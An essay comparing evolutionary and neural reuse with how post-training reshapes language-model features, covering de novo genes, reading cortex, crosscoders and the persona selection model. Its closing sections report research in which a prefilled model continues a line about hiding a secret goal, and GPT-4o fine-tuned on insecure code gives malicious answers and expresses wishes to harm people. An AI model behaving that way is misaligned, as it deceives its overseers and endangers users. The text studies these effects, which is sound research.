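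By contrast, in *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. By the same measure, it solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model had already learned to reason by distillation, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can extend such a model, but it may not apply to a raw base model. Du and colleagues also trained for 2,000 further steps, and the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. They call this a genuine gain in reasoning, but the figure measures single attempts, so more reliable use of old solutions could explain it.

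Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to pass@k itself, because it counts a correct answer even when the reasoning is wrong. A model that guesses at random among 20 plausible answers has a 96 percent chance of giving the right one at least once in 64 attempts. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained model kept its advantage at large k. This weakens the claim that base models can already solve everything their trained versions can, especially for problems with short numerical answers.

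There is good evidence that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make existing solutions more likely, but it is much less clear that this is all longer runs do. Whether a solution already existed before training also can't be settled without specifying k, the number of attempts allowed, because a language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some tiny probability. A solution that turns up once in 20 attempts is plausibly an existing ability that training could switch on, but one that would turn up once in a billion is not.

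A better test would use problems that the base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts and the trained model solves with sound reasoning. Researchers could look in the saved base model for each step of the successful solution. If all the steps are there, training has combined old parts in a new way, as evolution did with the appendage network in the butterfly's wing, but if any step is missing, training has built something new.

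## New genes and new features that are not made from old ones

Not every gene can have evolved from an earlier gene. The clearest exceptions are de novo genes, which arise from DNA that did not previously code for a protein. Casola, Luria and colleagues (2025) recount in *De Novo Genes* that biologists generally dismissed this possibility, and that François Jacob notably thought it highly improbable. Biologists changed their minds in the 2000s, when they could compare the genomes of closely related species.

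### How non-coding DNA becomes a gene

A cell makes a protein in two stages. It first copies a stretch of DNA into RNA (transcription), then reads the RNA three letters at a time and adds one amino acid for each triplet (translation). Reading begins at a start triplet and ends at the first stop triplet, and the stretch between them is called an open reading frame. To become a gene, non-coding DNA must acquire both transcription and an open reading frame.

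Short reading frames are common by chance. Three of the 64 possible triplets mean "stop". If all triplets were equally likely, a run of n triplets would have a (61/64)ⁿ chance of containing no stop, which is 24 percent for 30 triplets and 0.8 percent for 100. A genome with hundreds of millions of letters should therefore contain many frames of either length.

Cells also transcribe a lot of noncoding DNA. *Structural and functional characterization of a putative de novo gene in Drosophila* describes a common route to a new gene, in which a mutation creates a reading frame in a region that the cell already transcribes. The reading frame can also appear before the region is transcribed. Most new transcripts soon disappear, and selection removes proteins that harm the cell but can preserve the few that help.

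Selection can't improve a protein before the cell makes it, so chance has to produce a first version that is already somewhat useful. Experiments with random proteins suggest this is unusual but possible. Most of the effects researchers have found in bacteria and human cells were harmful, but one artificial protein protected cells from a toxin.

Even a de novo gene depends on older parts. The cell transcribes and translates it with machinery it already has, and simulations suggest that new genes are more likely to evolve near old ones, where they can use existing regulatory regions. In Gould and Vrba's scheme, the DNA could count as an exaptation, since it is a nonaptation that later became useful, although the protein did not come from an earlier gene.

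To show that a gene arose de novo, biologists find the matching stretch of DNA in related species, check that it contains no reading frame, and identify the mutation that created one. This method requires close relatives. *A Continuum of Evolving De Novo Genes Drives Protein-Coding Novelty in Drosophila* reports that more of a fly's unmatched genes had no identifiable counterpart in other genomes when the nearest comparison species was more distant (r = 0.88). The researchers could classify only two genes as de novo in the species with the most distant relatives.

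Researchers also often cannot tell whether a new gene does anything. Yeast cells may regularly translate thousands of candidate genes found in no other species. Disabling some of them affects the cell, but most show no sign that selection is preserving their sequence. Some researchers proposed that several human genes arose de novo and play a role in brain development, but others then argued that some of these genes occur throughout the mammals.

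### Two antifreeze proteins

Antarctic notothenioids and Arctic codfishes have evolved almost the same antifreeze protein from different starting materials. Both proteins are antifreeze glycoproteins, long chains that repeat a unit of three amino acids, usually threonine, alanine and alanine. A sugar attached to each threonine binds to ice crystals in the blood and stops them growing. Neither protein is related to the eelpout's antifreeze.

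The Antarctic antifreeze gene comes from a gene for a digestive enzyme. *Genomics of cold adaptations in the Antarctic notothenioid fish radiation* describes the antifreeze gene's two coding parts. The first encodes a signal peptide, a tag that directs the protein out of the cell, and the second encodes many antifreeze molecules in a row, which the fish then cuts apart. In 1997, Chen, DeVries and Cheng traced both ends of the gene, including the part for the signal peptide, to a gene for trypsinogen, the inactive form of the enzyme trypsin. They traced the middle to a nine-letter piece of the trypsinogen gene that was copied again and again.

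*A chromosome-level reference genome of the Antarctic blackfin icefish Chaenocephalus aceratus* reports nine antifreeze genes, ten trypsinogen genes and two hybrids of antifreeze and enzyme genes, all in the same region of the genome. The hybrids look like surviving intermediates, which fits the proposed history, but repeated sequences make it hard to predict exactly where each gene begins and ends.

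The codfish gene evolved from non-coding DNA and has no such ancestor. According to *De novo gene birth*, its reading frame appeared before the promoter, the stretch of DNA where transcription starts. Its protein has its own signal peptide and 20 to 500 of the three-part repeats. The date is less certain, since *The Origins and Functions of De Novo Genes* gives about 3 million years ago and *Assessing structure and disorder prediction tools for de novo emerged proteins* gives about 15 million.

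The two proteins show that even a close match in sequence and function doesn't establish a shared origin. A simple repeat that binds ice could apparently evolve from more than one starting point, and selection in freezing water favoured it each time.

Biologists disagree about how to classify the Antarctic gene. Casola and colleagues describe it as partly de novo, *The Spruce Budworm Genome* treats it as a de novo gene, and *Assessing structure and disorder prediction tools* says it is not one. Much of this disagreement disappears if we consider the gene's parts separately. The signal peptide is old and still directs a protein out of the cell, while the part that binds ice is new except for the nine letters it started from.

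### Old genes that look new

Lineage-specific genes, which have no known relatives outside a group of species, are common. Earlier studies estimated that 1 percent of human genes are found only in primates and that 25 percent of ash tree genes are found only in that species. Biologists often interpret lineage-specific genes as new, but a gene can also look new because its relatives have changed too much to recognise, which is called homology detection failure.

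Weisman, Murray and Eddy (2020), in *Many, but not all, lineage-specific genes can be explained by homology detection failure*, modelled how quickly a relative becomes unrecognisable. Search programs give each pair of proteins a similarity score, which falls as the species diverge. If a protein changes at a constant rate, the expected score is

S(t) = Le⁻ᴿᵗ,

where t is the evolutionary distance between the species, L depends mainly on the protein's length and R on how fast it changes. In their yeast data, a score below about 37 was too low to count as a match. A protein with L = 400 reaches this threshold at t = 2.38/R, while one with L = 100 reaches it at t = 0.99/R. At the same rate of change, the shorter protein therefore becomes undetectable in less than half the time.

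Weisman and colleagues estimated L and R for each gene from species in which its relatives were detectable. They then calculated the chance of detecting a relative, if one existed, in the nearest species outside the group. This chance was below 5 percent for 55 percent of 155 lineage-specific yeast genes and 46 percent of 1,278 fruit fly genes. The absence of a match is therefore no reason to think that these genes are new. As a check, the model was applied to genes with known relatives outside the group, and it correctly gave more than 97 percent of them a very high chance of detection.

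A more sensitive search found some of the missing relatives. Genes often keep the same neighbours as species diverge, so the researchers could compare a yeast gene with whatever lay between the same neighbours in another species. Because there was only one candidate to compare, a score of 24 was enough to count as a match. They could locate the matching place for 19 of the genes whose relatives might have gone undetected, and 11 of those had a recognisable relative there.

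Across six groups of yeasts and insects, 10 to 20 percent of lineage-specific genes should have had detectable relatives but did not. These are the best candidates for new genes, but not all of them are new. The search by neighbouring genes found relatives for at least 12 of 25 such yeast genes. One was *Spo13*, which other researchers had proposed as a de novo gene. A burst of rapid change could make an old gene like this look new.

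In *Synteny-based analyses indicate that sequence divergence is not the main source of orphan genes*, Vakirlis, Carvunis and McLysaght (2020) reached a lower estimate by using gene order from the start. They counted how often two genes with the same neighbours in different species had lost all detectable similarity, then applied that rate to the whole genome. For example, if 1 percent of genes with the same neighbours had no detectable match and 4 percent of all genes had none, divergence would explain a quarter of the unmatched genes. They estimated that divergence explains at most a third on average, with upper limits of 45 percent for a group of yeasts, 20 percent for a group of flies and 24 percent for primates.

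Weisman and colleagues replied that genes whose neighbours stay the same change more slowly than other genes, so they lose their similarity less often. When they restricted their own yeast analysis to such genes, they got a figure close to the lower one. Vakirlis and colleagues had checked for a difference in rates and found it almost negligible across the whole genome, but they could not check the unmatched genes directly.

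The two estimates also measure different things. Weisman and colleagues counted the genes that detection failure could explain, which may include new genes that are short and change fast. Vakirlis and colleagues tried to estimate how many genes it actually explains. The genes it doesn't explain are not all de novo, because a gene can also come from another species.

A third method gives a figure near the lower estimate. Tassios, de Leuw and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning can distinguish orphans that have resulted from sequence divergence beyond recognition*, trained classifiers on simulated proteins to recognise the faint traces of a lost relative. The classifiers identified about 30 percent of unmatched genes in gut bacteria as old genes that had diverged. This estimate is rough, because their accuracy on simulated proteins fell from about 90 percent at moderate divergence to 70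 percent at the highest. Vakirlis also worked on this study, and the result for gut bacteria may not hold for yeasts and flies.

### Features that seem to exist only in a chat model

The same mistake can occur when researchers compare two neural networks. Their tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that Lindsey and colleagues adapted in 2024 to learn from two models at once. For a base model and the chat model made from it, each feature j has one strength fⱼ but two directions:

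h_base ≈ b_base + Σ fⱼdⱼ,base

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ fⱼdⱼ,chat.

A feature helps to reconstruct both models if both of its directions are long. If the base direction has shrunk to almost nothing, the researchers label the feature "chat-only", which suggests, perhaps wrongly, that fine-tuning created it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these labels were wrong. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse by adding a penalty to the loss,

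λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖),

where the double bars stand for a direction's length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty can produce false chat-only features in two ways.

In the first, called complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a weak direction. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its direction should have length c. Training minimises (c − x)² + λx, where x is the learned length, so x is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, a chat direction of length 1 shrinks to 0.6, and a base direction of length 0.3 disappears. The crosscoder then labels the feature chat-only, although the base model has it at 30 percent of the chat model's strength. In much the same way, an old gene looks new when its resemblance to a relative falls below a similarity threshold.

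In the second, called latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a chat-only copy and a base-only copy. The penalty is 2λf for a shared feature with two directions of length 1, and λf for each copy. The total is the same, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions matched exactly.

They tested for both errors by measuring how much of a chat-only feature was present in the base model's activations. For each model, they found the scale at which the feature best fit the activations, then divided the base model's scale by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To separate the two errors, they calculated one ratio for the crosscoder's reconstruction and another for what the reconstruction missed.

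The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only in a small Gemma model, but most of them failed the test. To pass, a feature needed a ratio below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the missing part. A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, largely solved this, and most of the chat-only features it found passed. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active, so one shared feature takes up one place within that limit and two copies take up two. It also doesn't penalise the length of the directions.

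The new crosscoder's chat-only features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that leaned most towards the chat model and split them in half by how strongly they leaned. They added each half separately to the base model's activations, then let the chat model's later layers produce the output. Near the start of a response, the more chat-leaning half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, compared with 6 percent for the other half. One feature responded when a user stated something false, and another when a user asked about the model's own experiences. About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Fine-tuning could plausibly add features there, because ordinary web text rarely contains these markers.

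But even a correctly labelled chat-only feature may not be new. Each feature has a single strength for both models, so one shared feature cannot represent an old direction that the chat model now uses on different text. The drifted refusal features that Galichin and colleagues studied could therefore look chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active on different text. Steering both models with the direction, as suggested earlier for drifted features, would help tell the two apart.

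Correcting the penalty may also leave an opposite bias, towards shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that standard crosscoders have this bias because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the loss more. Their version reserves some features for each model and sets those features' directions in the other model to zero. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, though it usually produced more false positives.

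Jiralerspong and Bricken then applied their crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model, to two unrelated chat models, Llama and Qwen. From a sample of the features exclusive to one model, they kept those that were active, interpretable and clearly affected the output when steered. They translated each feature's direction into the other model and steered both models. The reserved features were more likely than a standard crosscoder's exclusive features to have an effect that did not carry over to the other model. The steering test was important because a reserved feature has no direction in the other model by design, even if that model has the concept. They did not compare a base model with its chat version, so their results don't show how many features fine-tuning creates.

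### When training builds new structure

Researchers agree that some features are new. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training mostly selects and refines characters that a model learned in pretraining, but they accept that not all of a post-trained model's representations come from pretraining. They add that reused features may be easier to interpret, in which case the known examples would overstate how common reuse is. A better way to look for new structure is to give a network a task for which it has few useful existing parts.

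Chess puzzles may be such a task for a small language model. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on them. These models start with little skill at chess, so any large improvement might come from new structure. But fine-tuning could also have built new tactics on old features for the pieces and the board. Pretraining text contains many chess games, and as Marks and colleagues point out, predicting how varied games continue requires an understanding of the rules. Training a model from random weights on the same puzzles would show how much pretraining contributed.

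New structure can form slowly, as when language models learn to reason in unfamiliar ciphers. Guo and colleagues (2025) prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to write out their reasoning in each of 28 ciphers, and measured their accuracy on mathematics problems. The strongest models reasoned well in rot13, a common cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, but struggled with lesser-known ones. Accuracy was higher for ciphers more common in pretraining data, and improved only slowly with more fine-tuning examples.

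Many of the models could translate a cipher accurately into English even when they could not reason in it. They had both parts that seem necessary, the cipher and the mathematics, but fine-tuning did not easily combine them. This fits the toy network described earlier, in which a connection to a working part grew quickly but a part that started near zero took much longer. These models might still learn to reason in an unfamiliar cipher with more training, since their accuracy was still rising, and later models may do better.

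Networks that start from random weights have nothing to reuse, so all their features have to form during training. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random weights and learned chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that many human chess concepts became readable from its activations as training went on. In 2025, Schut and colleagues described concepts in AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human knowledge, and four grandmasters who studied examples of them became better at solving similar positions.

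AlphaZero shows that a reward for winning can build complex features without any pretraining on human examples. Training from reward alone can also fail, as in Hanna and Corrado's grid experiment, where untrained agents never reached the reward and so learned nothing. Self-play avoids this problem because even games between bad players sometimes have a winner. It also provides far more practice than most fine-tuning. We therefore expect post-training to create more new features when runs are long, rewards are frequent and the model's existing abilities leave much of the task unsolved.

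## How reading reuses the visual cortex

Writing is only a few thousand years old, and literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred, according to *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026). That is too recent for natural selection to have built a part of the brain for reading. Yet good readers of any script use much the same small patch of visual cortex, on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area. Hannagan (2015) finds its position puzzling because it hardly varies between people, fonts or even senses.

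This makes reading an unusually clear case of reuse. Biologists could disagree about whether selection had shaped the spotted hyena's anatomy for its present use, but we already know that selection did not shape the patch for reading. The open questions are what the patch did before and how much of that it still does.

### Neuronal recycling and neural reuse

Dehaene and Cohen (2007) set out the main explanation, the neuronal recycling hypothesis, in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*. It holds that a person who learns a cultural skill such as reading or arithmetic has to use existing brain circuits. In a passage quoted in *A cultural side effect*, they write that these circuits must be "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" to take on the new skill. For reading, the obvious candidates are the circuits that recognise objects, because they can already identify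 a cup at any size and in any position, and a reader has to do the same with letters.

The hypothesis makes three predictions. Few patches of cortex will suit a given skill, so readers of every script should use the same one. Scripts should also suit the visual system, because people would struggle to learn one that didn't. For example, we naturally treat a shape and its mirror image as the same thing, which works for cups but not for b and d. A script made up mostly of mirror-image pairs should therefore be hard to learn. Finally, when reading takes over some of the cortex that served an older function, that function may suffer.

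*The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* applies the hypothesis to reading graphs. A referee objected that the hypothesis is useful only if some cultural inventions do not depend on recycling. The researchers replied that every cultural invention must depend on it, because cultural inventions by definition go beyond what we inherited. This reply makes the general claim true by definition, so only the more specific predictions can support or undermine the hypothesis.

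*Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) describes a broader family of theories in which circuits commonly take on new uses, during both evolution and an individual's development, often without losing their old ones. On these theories, a brain area normally serves many tasks, much as lactate dehydrogenase works as an enzyme in a duck's heart and as a lens protein in its eye. Dehaene and Cohen's hypothesis is narrower because it concerns skills too recent to have evolved, and it leads us to expect more competition between the old use and the new.

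The two views still overlap. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* defines recycling in the narrow sense as reuse in which the old function at least partly survives and limits what people can easily learn. Learning that overwrote an unneeded function would not count as recycling.

### Comparing readers with non-readers

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) investigated what the word area does in people who cannot read. For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, they scanned 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal using functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Ten were illiterate, 21 had learned to read as adults, and 32 had learned at school. The illiterate participants had no particular difficulty with learning, but their families all came from rural areas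 where almost no schools had been within reach.

In illiterate adults, the area responded to faces. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* reports that literacy made it respond to text and reduced its response to faces and checkerboards. *From Action to Cognition* reports that faces activated both sides of the brain equally in illiterate people but activated the right side more in literate people. Dehaene and colleagues speculated that literacy might make people worse at perceiving faces.

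Literate and illiterate adults usually differ in much more than reading, so the researchers recruited 11 of the literate Brazilians from the same communities as the illiterate participants. These 11 had similar jobs and only two to seven years of early schooling. The researchers could not rule out that readers see more faces, for instance in magazines, though all the Brazilian participants had televisions at home. The more serious limitation is that the study had only ten illiterate participants, all Brazilian.

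In a larger study in northern India, *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (2019), Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues found that reading reused visual areas without shrinking or moving those that respond to faces, houses and tools. They scanned more than ninety adults (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, 2019), who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Readers also had stronger responses in early visual areas to images other than text, and their brain activity for text and for faces was more alike.

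Cosmos' *Learning to read may enhance brains visual responses* also reports that better readers responded more strongly to checkerboards, faces and tools in the left posterior fusiform gyrus, a region in or near the word area. The researchers recruited 29 illiterate adults for a six-month course in reading and writing Hindi, and found no evidence that the learners' brain areas for objects shrank.

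The two studies conflict on whether literacy reduces responses to faces and checkerboards. The Indian sample was larger, and some responses to other images rose with literacy, so its result is more than a failure to detect a loss. Location could explain part of the difference if the 2010 reduction was confined to the centre of the word area. Six months may also be too short for an adult beginner to show a loss that takes years of practice. On present evidence, it is safer to say that reading comes to use cortex that already responds to objects than that it displaces responses to faces.

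### Following children as they learn

For *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned the same ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school, which avoided comparing people with different lives. The later paper *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* reports that the children's responses to words appeared in cortex that had previously responded more to pictures of tools than to other pictures, while another later study, of older children, describes the same cortex as unspecialised. Both descriptions could fit if the earlier preference for tools was weak.

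That later study, *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development* by Nordt, Gomez and colleagues (2021), followed 29 children, aged 5 to 12 at the start, for up to five years. The analysis used 128 scanning sessions in which the children looked at pictures from ten categories, including made-up words, numbers, faces, limbs, headless bodies and cars. The researchers measured how much cortex responded more strongly to each category than to the others.

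On the left side, the volume of cortex that responded most to words doubled, from about 500 cubic millimetres at ages 5 to 9 to about 1,000 at ages 13 to 17. Over the same period, the volume that responded most to limbs halved. The word volume grew by an estimated 4.1 cubic millimetres a month, while the limb volume shrank by an estimated 3.8. The volume that responded most to faces also grew, although researchers had earlier predicted that words would take over cortex from faces.

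In younger children, the areas that later developed a preference for words preferred limbs. By the teens, their preference for limbs was gone. In the outer part of this visual region, the preference for limbs did not decline significantly outside the areas that were growing or shrinking.

However, a preference for one category is measured relative to others, so it can weaken even if the response to that category stays the same. Suppose a patch of visual cortex responds at strength 1 to limbs and 0.6 to each of eight other categories, including words. Its response to limbs is 0.4 above the average for the other categories. If only its response to words changes, rising to 1.4, that average rises to 0.7 and the difference falls to 0.3.

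Nordt and colleagues checked for this by leaving words out of the comparison, and the preference for limbs still fell. But the response to limbs did not fall significantly in the patch that came to prefer words. It fell in the shrinking limb region nearby, where the response to adult faces rose. The study is therefore good evidence that cortex changes its preference during childhood, but weaker evidence that the new word patch stopped processing images of limbs.

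Reading also can't explain all of the change. On the right side, the cortex that preferred limbs shrank by 3.4 cubic millimetres a month, though the cortex that preferred words did not detectably grow. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* found a similar decline in another part of the brain. Viewing habits may be part of the reason, since eye-tracking studies show that children look more at hands and adults look more at text. But viewing habits do not readily explain why the decline was greater on the left. Competition from words could account for the difference between the two sides in the region that Nordt and colleagues studied.

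Children usually learn to read as they grow older, so only an experiment can separate the effects of reading and age. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes one in which researchers randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in either reading or spoken language. They recorded brain activity before and after with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The two kinds of lesson changed visual responses in different ways, but the reading lessons did not clearly strengthen the response to words by weakening responses to faces or objects. Random assignment makes this the best evidence that reading lessons themselves change the visual cortex. It is less useful for judging whether learning to read weakens other responses, because the lessons covered only the early stages of reading and the changes that Nordt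 and colleagues measured took years.

### What readers lose

A weaker brain response to faces does not necessarily make people worse at recognising them. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, an editorial on a collection of studies, describes a large study of children in which learning to read had no apparent effect on general tests of visual skill. The editorial suggests that reading may change only the visual habits that interfere with it, such as treating mirror images as the same.

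There is some evidence for a narrow impairment of this kind. Readers have to learn that b and d are different, which means suppressing the habit of treating mirror images as the same. That habit is useful for recognizing objects, since a cup is the same cup whichever way its handle points. *A cultural side effect* reports that learning to read interferes with judging the identity of familiar objects.

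Literate adults also process faces differently from illiterate adults. *Let's face it* describes an experiment in which people had to attend to one part of a face and ignore the rest. Illiterate adults were more likely to process the face as a whole, even when this hindered them, and the same was true of houses. The researchers' interpretation is that readers can look at things more flexibly when it helps. Face perception, the older function, has therefore changed but has not clearly become worse.

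### Whether the same neurons do both jobs

Reading passes two of the three tests of reuse fairly well. First, the cortex was there before the skill, and work on monkeys that had never learned letters suggests that the corresponding part of their brains could be a starting point for recognising written words. Second, reading depends on this region. Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* describes a person with epilepsy who could no longer read normally after surgeons removed it, and whose brain response to written words disappeared.

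It is harder to tell whether individual neurons in the patch switched from limbs to words. Nordt and colleagues scanned the brain in cubes 2.4 millimetres across, and each cube of cortex contains a huge number of neurons. The neurons that respond to words in a teenager may be the ones that responded to limbs ten years earlier, or nearby neurons that did little at the time. Large blocks of a language model pose the same problem, because two tasks can use the same block without sharing any computation. Nordt and colleagues say that only future research can establish whether single neurons change what they respond to.

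Researchers can examine every unit in an artificial network. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) retrained image-recognition networks to recognise written words. A small subset of units, resembling the visual word form area, became specialised for words in the script the network had learned.

These units responded to particular letters in particular positions, counted from the left or right end of the word. This distinguishes words that contain the same letters, such as FORM and FROM. A unit for "R second from the left" would respond to FROM but not to FORM. Counting from the right helps with words of different lengths. For example, R is second from the right in both FORM and STORM.

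In 2021, Hannagan and colleagues retrained an image network to recognize words. They reported that disabling its reading units caused a deficit specific to reading, so those units apparently mattered little for recognizing objects after retraining. This is closer to reading replacing an earlier function than sharing units with it. Showing that the units had an earlier function would require checking what they responded to in the version of the network saved before it was trained on words.

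The networks' resemblance to the brain suggests that people may use the same code but does not show it, because a network can find a workable solution that the brain does not use. Recordings from single neurons in readers would test this more directly. The networks do show that a system built for recognising objects can learn to read without new parts designed for letters.

### Reuse within one lifetime

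Each reader develops a visual word form area by learning to read, whereas birds inherit feathers that selection reshaped for flight over many generations. The child of two fluent readers starts with the same task as the child of two people who cannot read, and the adults in Brazil and Portugal who learned late did so without any change in their genes. Evolution supplied the object-recognition circuits, whose ability to handle letters is an exaptation for reading, and learning then adjusted them in a step that resembles fine-tuning.

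Unlike most fine-tuning, learning to read leaves the old task in regular use. A person who is learning to read still sees faces, hands and tools all day, so the visual cortex keeps performing its earlier function. Fine-tuning on new examples alone provides no such practice, which is one cause of catastrophic forgetting. Continued practice may be why the losses from reading seem small. To test this, one could retrain two copies of an image network on words, keep pictures in the training data for only one, and compare how well each still recognises objects.

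Reading also had the advantage that the task could change to suit the learner, whereas a network being fine-tuned usually has to adapt to whatever examples its developers choose. People invented scripts and could abandon letter shapes that readers found difficult. The researchers who studied monkeys mention a similar proposal for arithmetic, that our inherited sense of quantity influenced the number symbols that cultures adopted.

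## Whether new goals are assembled from pretrained concepts

The reused parts in the cases so far were mostly abilities, such as recognising shapes or checking a sum. Post-training also changes what a language model uses its abilities for, which raises the question of whether its goals come from old parts too. A goal here means a stable tendency to bring about some outcome across situations, whether or not the system feels anything. A chess program has a goal in this sense if it wins from many positions and against many opponents, but always opening with the same move is only a habit.

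### Wanting and representing

One argument suggests that new goals must come from old concepts, because an agent can only want what it can represent. Medieval philosophers had a similar maxim, that we cannot will what we do not first know. When post-training begins, everything a language model can represent comes from pretraining. Post-training can therefore direct the model's behaviour towards approval, money or a correct answer, for which it probably has features, but not towards an outcome that the network does not represent.

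The argument holds only until training builds new features, as AlphaZero's training did without any human games. It also doesn't account for systems that reliably bring about an outcome they don't represent. A bacterium that changes direction less often while the concentration of food around it is rising will end up near the food, though nothing in the cell represents that location.

Another reply is that deliberation can create new objects of desire. Someone with a vague wish to be useful may think it over for months and end up wanting to found a kind of school that nobody had thought of. A defender of the argument can answer that she built this goal from concepts she already had, such as children, teaching and cost. Both points can be right, because even a thousand concepts, taken three at a time, give about 166 million combinations. So even if every goal consists of pretrained concepts,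 we can't predict from a list of them which goals a model will acquire. Post-training might select a goal that some character in the pretraining text already had, or assemble a new one.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026, mostly describes selection. A persona is a character, with traits and goals, that a language model can represent and enact. Pretraining produces personas because prediction requires them. In one example, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model must keep track of what each of them wants. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits and goals largely determine how the finished model behaves.

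On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. If fine-tuning teaches the model to give answer y to prompt x, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would say y. In its simplest form, this is Bayes's rule. For two possible characters A and B,

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B).

Suppose the odds that a character is a malicious programmer rather than a careful one start at 1 to 999. If a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a careful one to write insecure code that nobody asked for, three such examples make the odds about even, and six raise them to about 1,000 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the odds stay the same. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning as only this kind of updating goes somewhat too far.

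They give several reasons to expect post-training to reuse personas. Simulating characters is a flexible way to pursue goals, since the same machinery works for many aims and beliefs. Post-training also requires little beyond simulating a character, because nearly all its examples are conversations in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person would. Some developers believe that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. Finally, deep learning probably favours existing mechanisms, as training did in the toy network with one pretrained part.

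Marks and colleagues compare personas to the forelimb of an early vertebrate, which evolution reshaped for different purposes in its descendants. Learning a separate kind of agency alongside personas would be like evolving new forelimb bones from scratch in an animal that already had them. The comparison makes reuse plausible, but it is weak evidence that nothing new will form. Codfish have fins that correspond to our arms, and they still evolved an antifreeze gene from non-coding DNA. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training would leave more room for agency that doesn't come from personas.

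In one example, they began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with an unfinished sentence about hiding its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this, whereas paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover. But completing a leading sentence doesn't show that the model has a stable tendency to make paperclips. A better test would look for a change that appears across unrelated prompts.

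### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found such a change in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding requests, which contained code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a desire to harm people. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

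Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests to say that it was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. What the examples imply about the author's intent seems to matter, as the calculation with two programmers would suggest. But by that calculation, thousands of examples should have made the malicious programmer a near certainty, and most of the model's answers were still not misaligned. Part of the reason may be that careless or sarcastic characters would also write such code.

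These tests count bad answers. If a model recommends a crime, its disposition extends beyond its training topic, but this is weaker evidence of a goal than if the model kept working towards the crime despite several obstacles. Most later experiments have the same limitation.

### Features that stand for characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from the model's pretraining data. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

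Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment while leaving the text coherent. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona", activates on the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the others activate on sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent.

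No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which one of the sarcasm features could produce. Fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement, while fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features. The new disposition therefore looks more like a mixture of existing personas than a copy of one.

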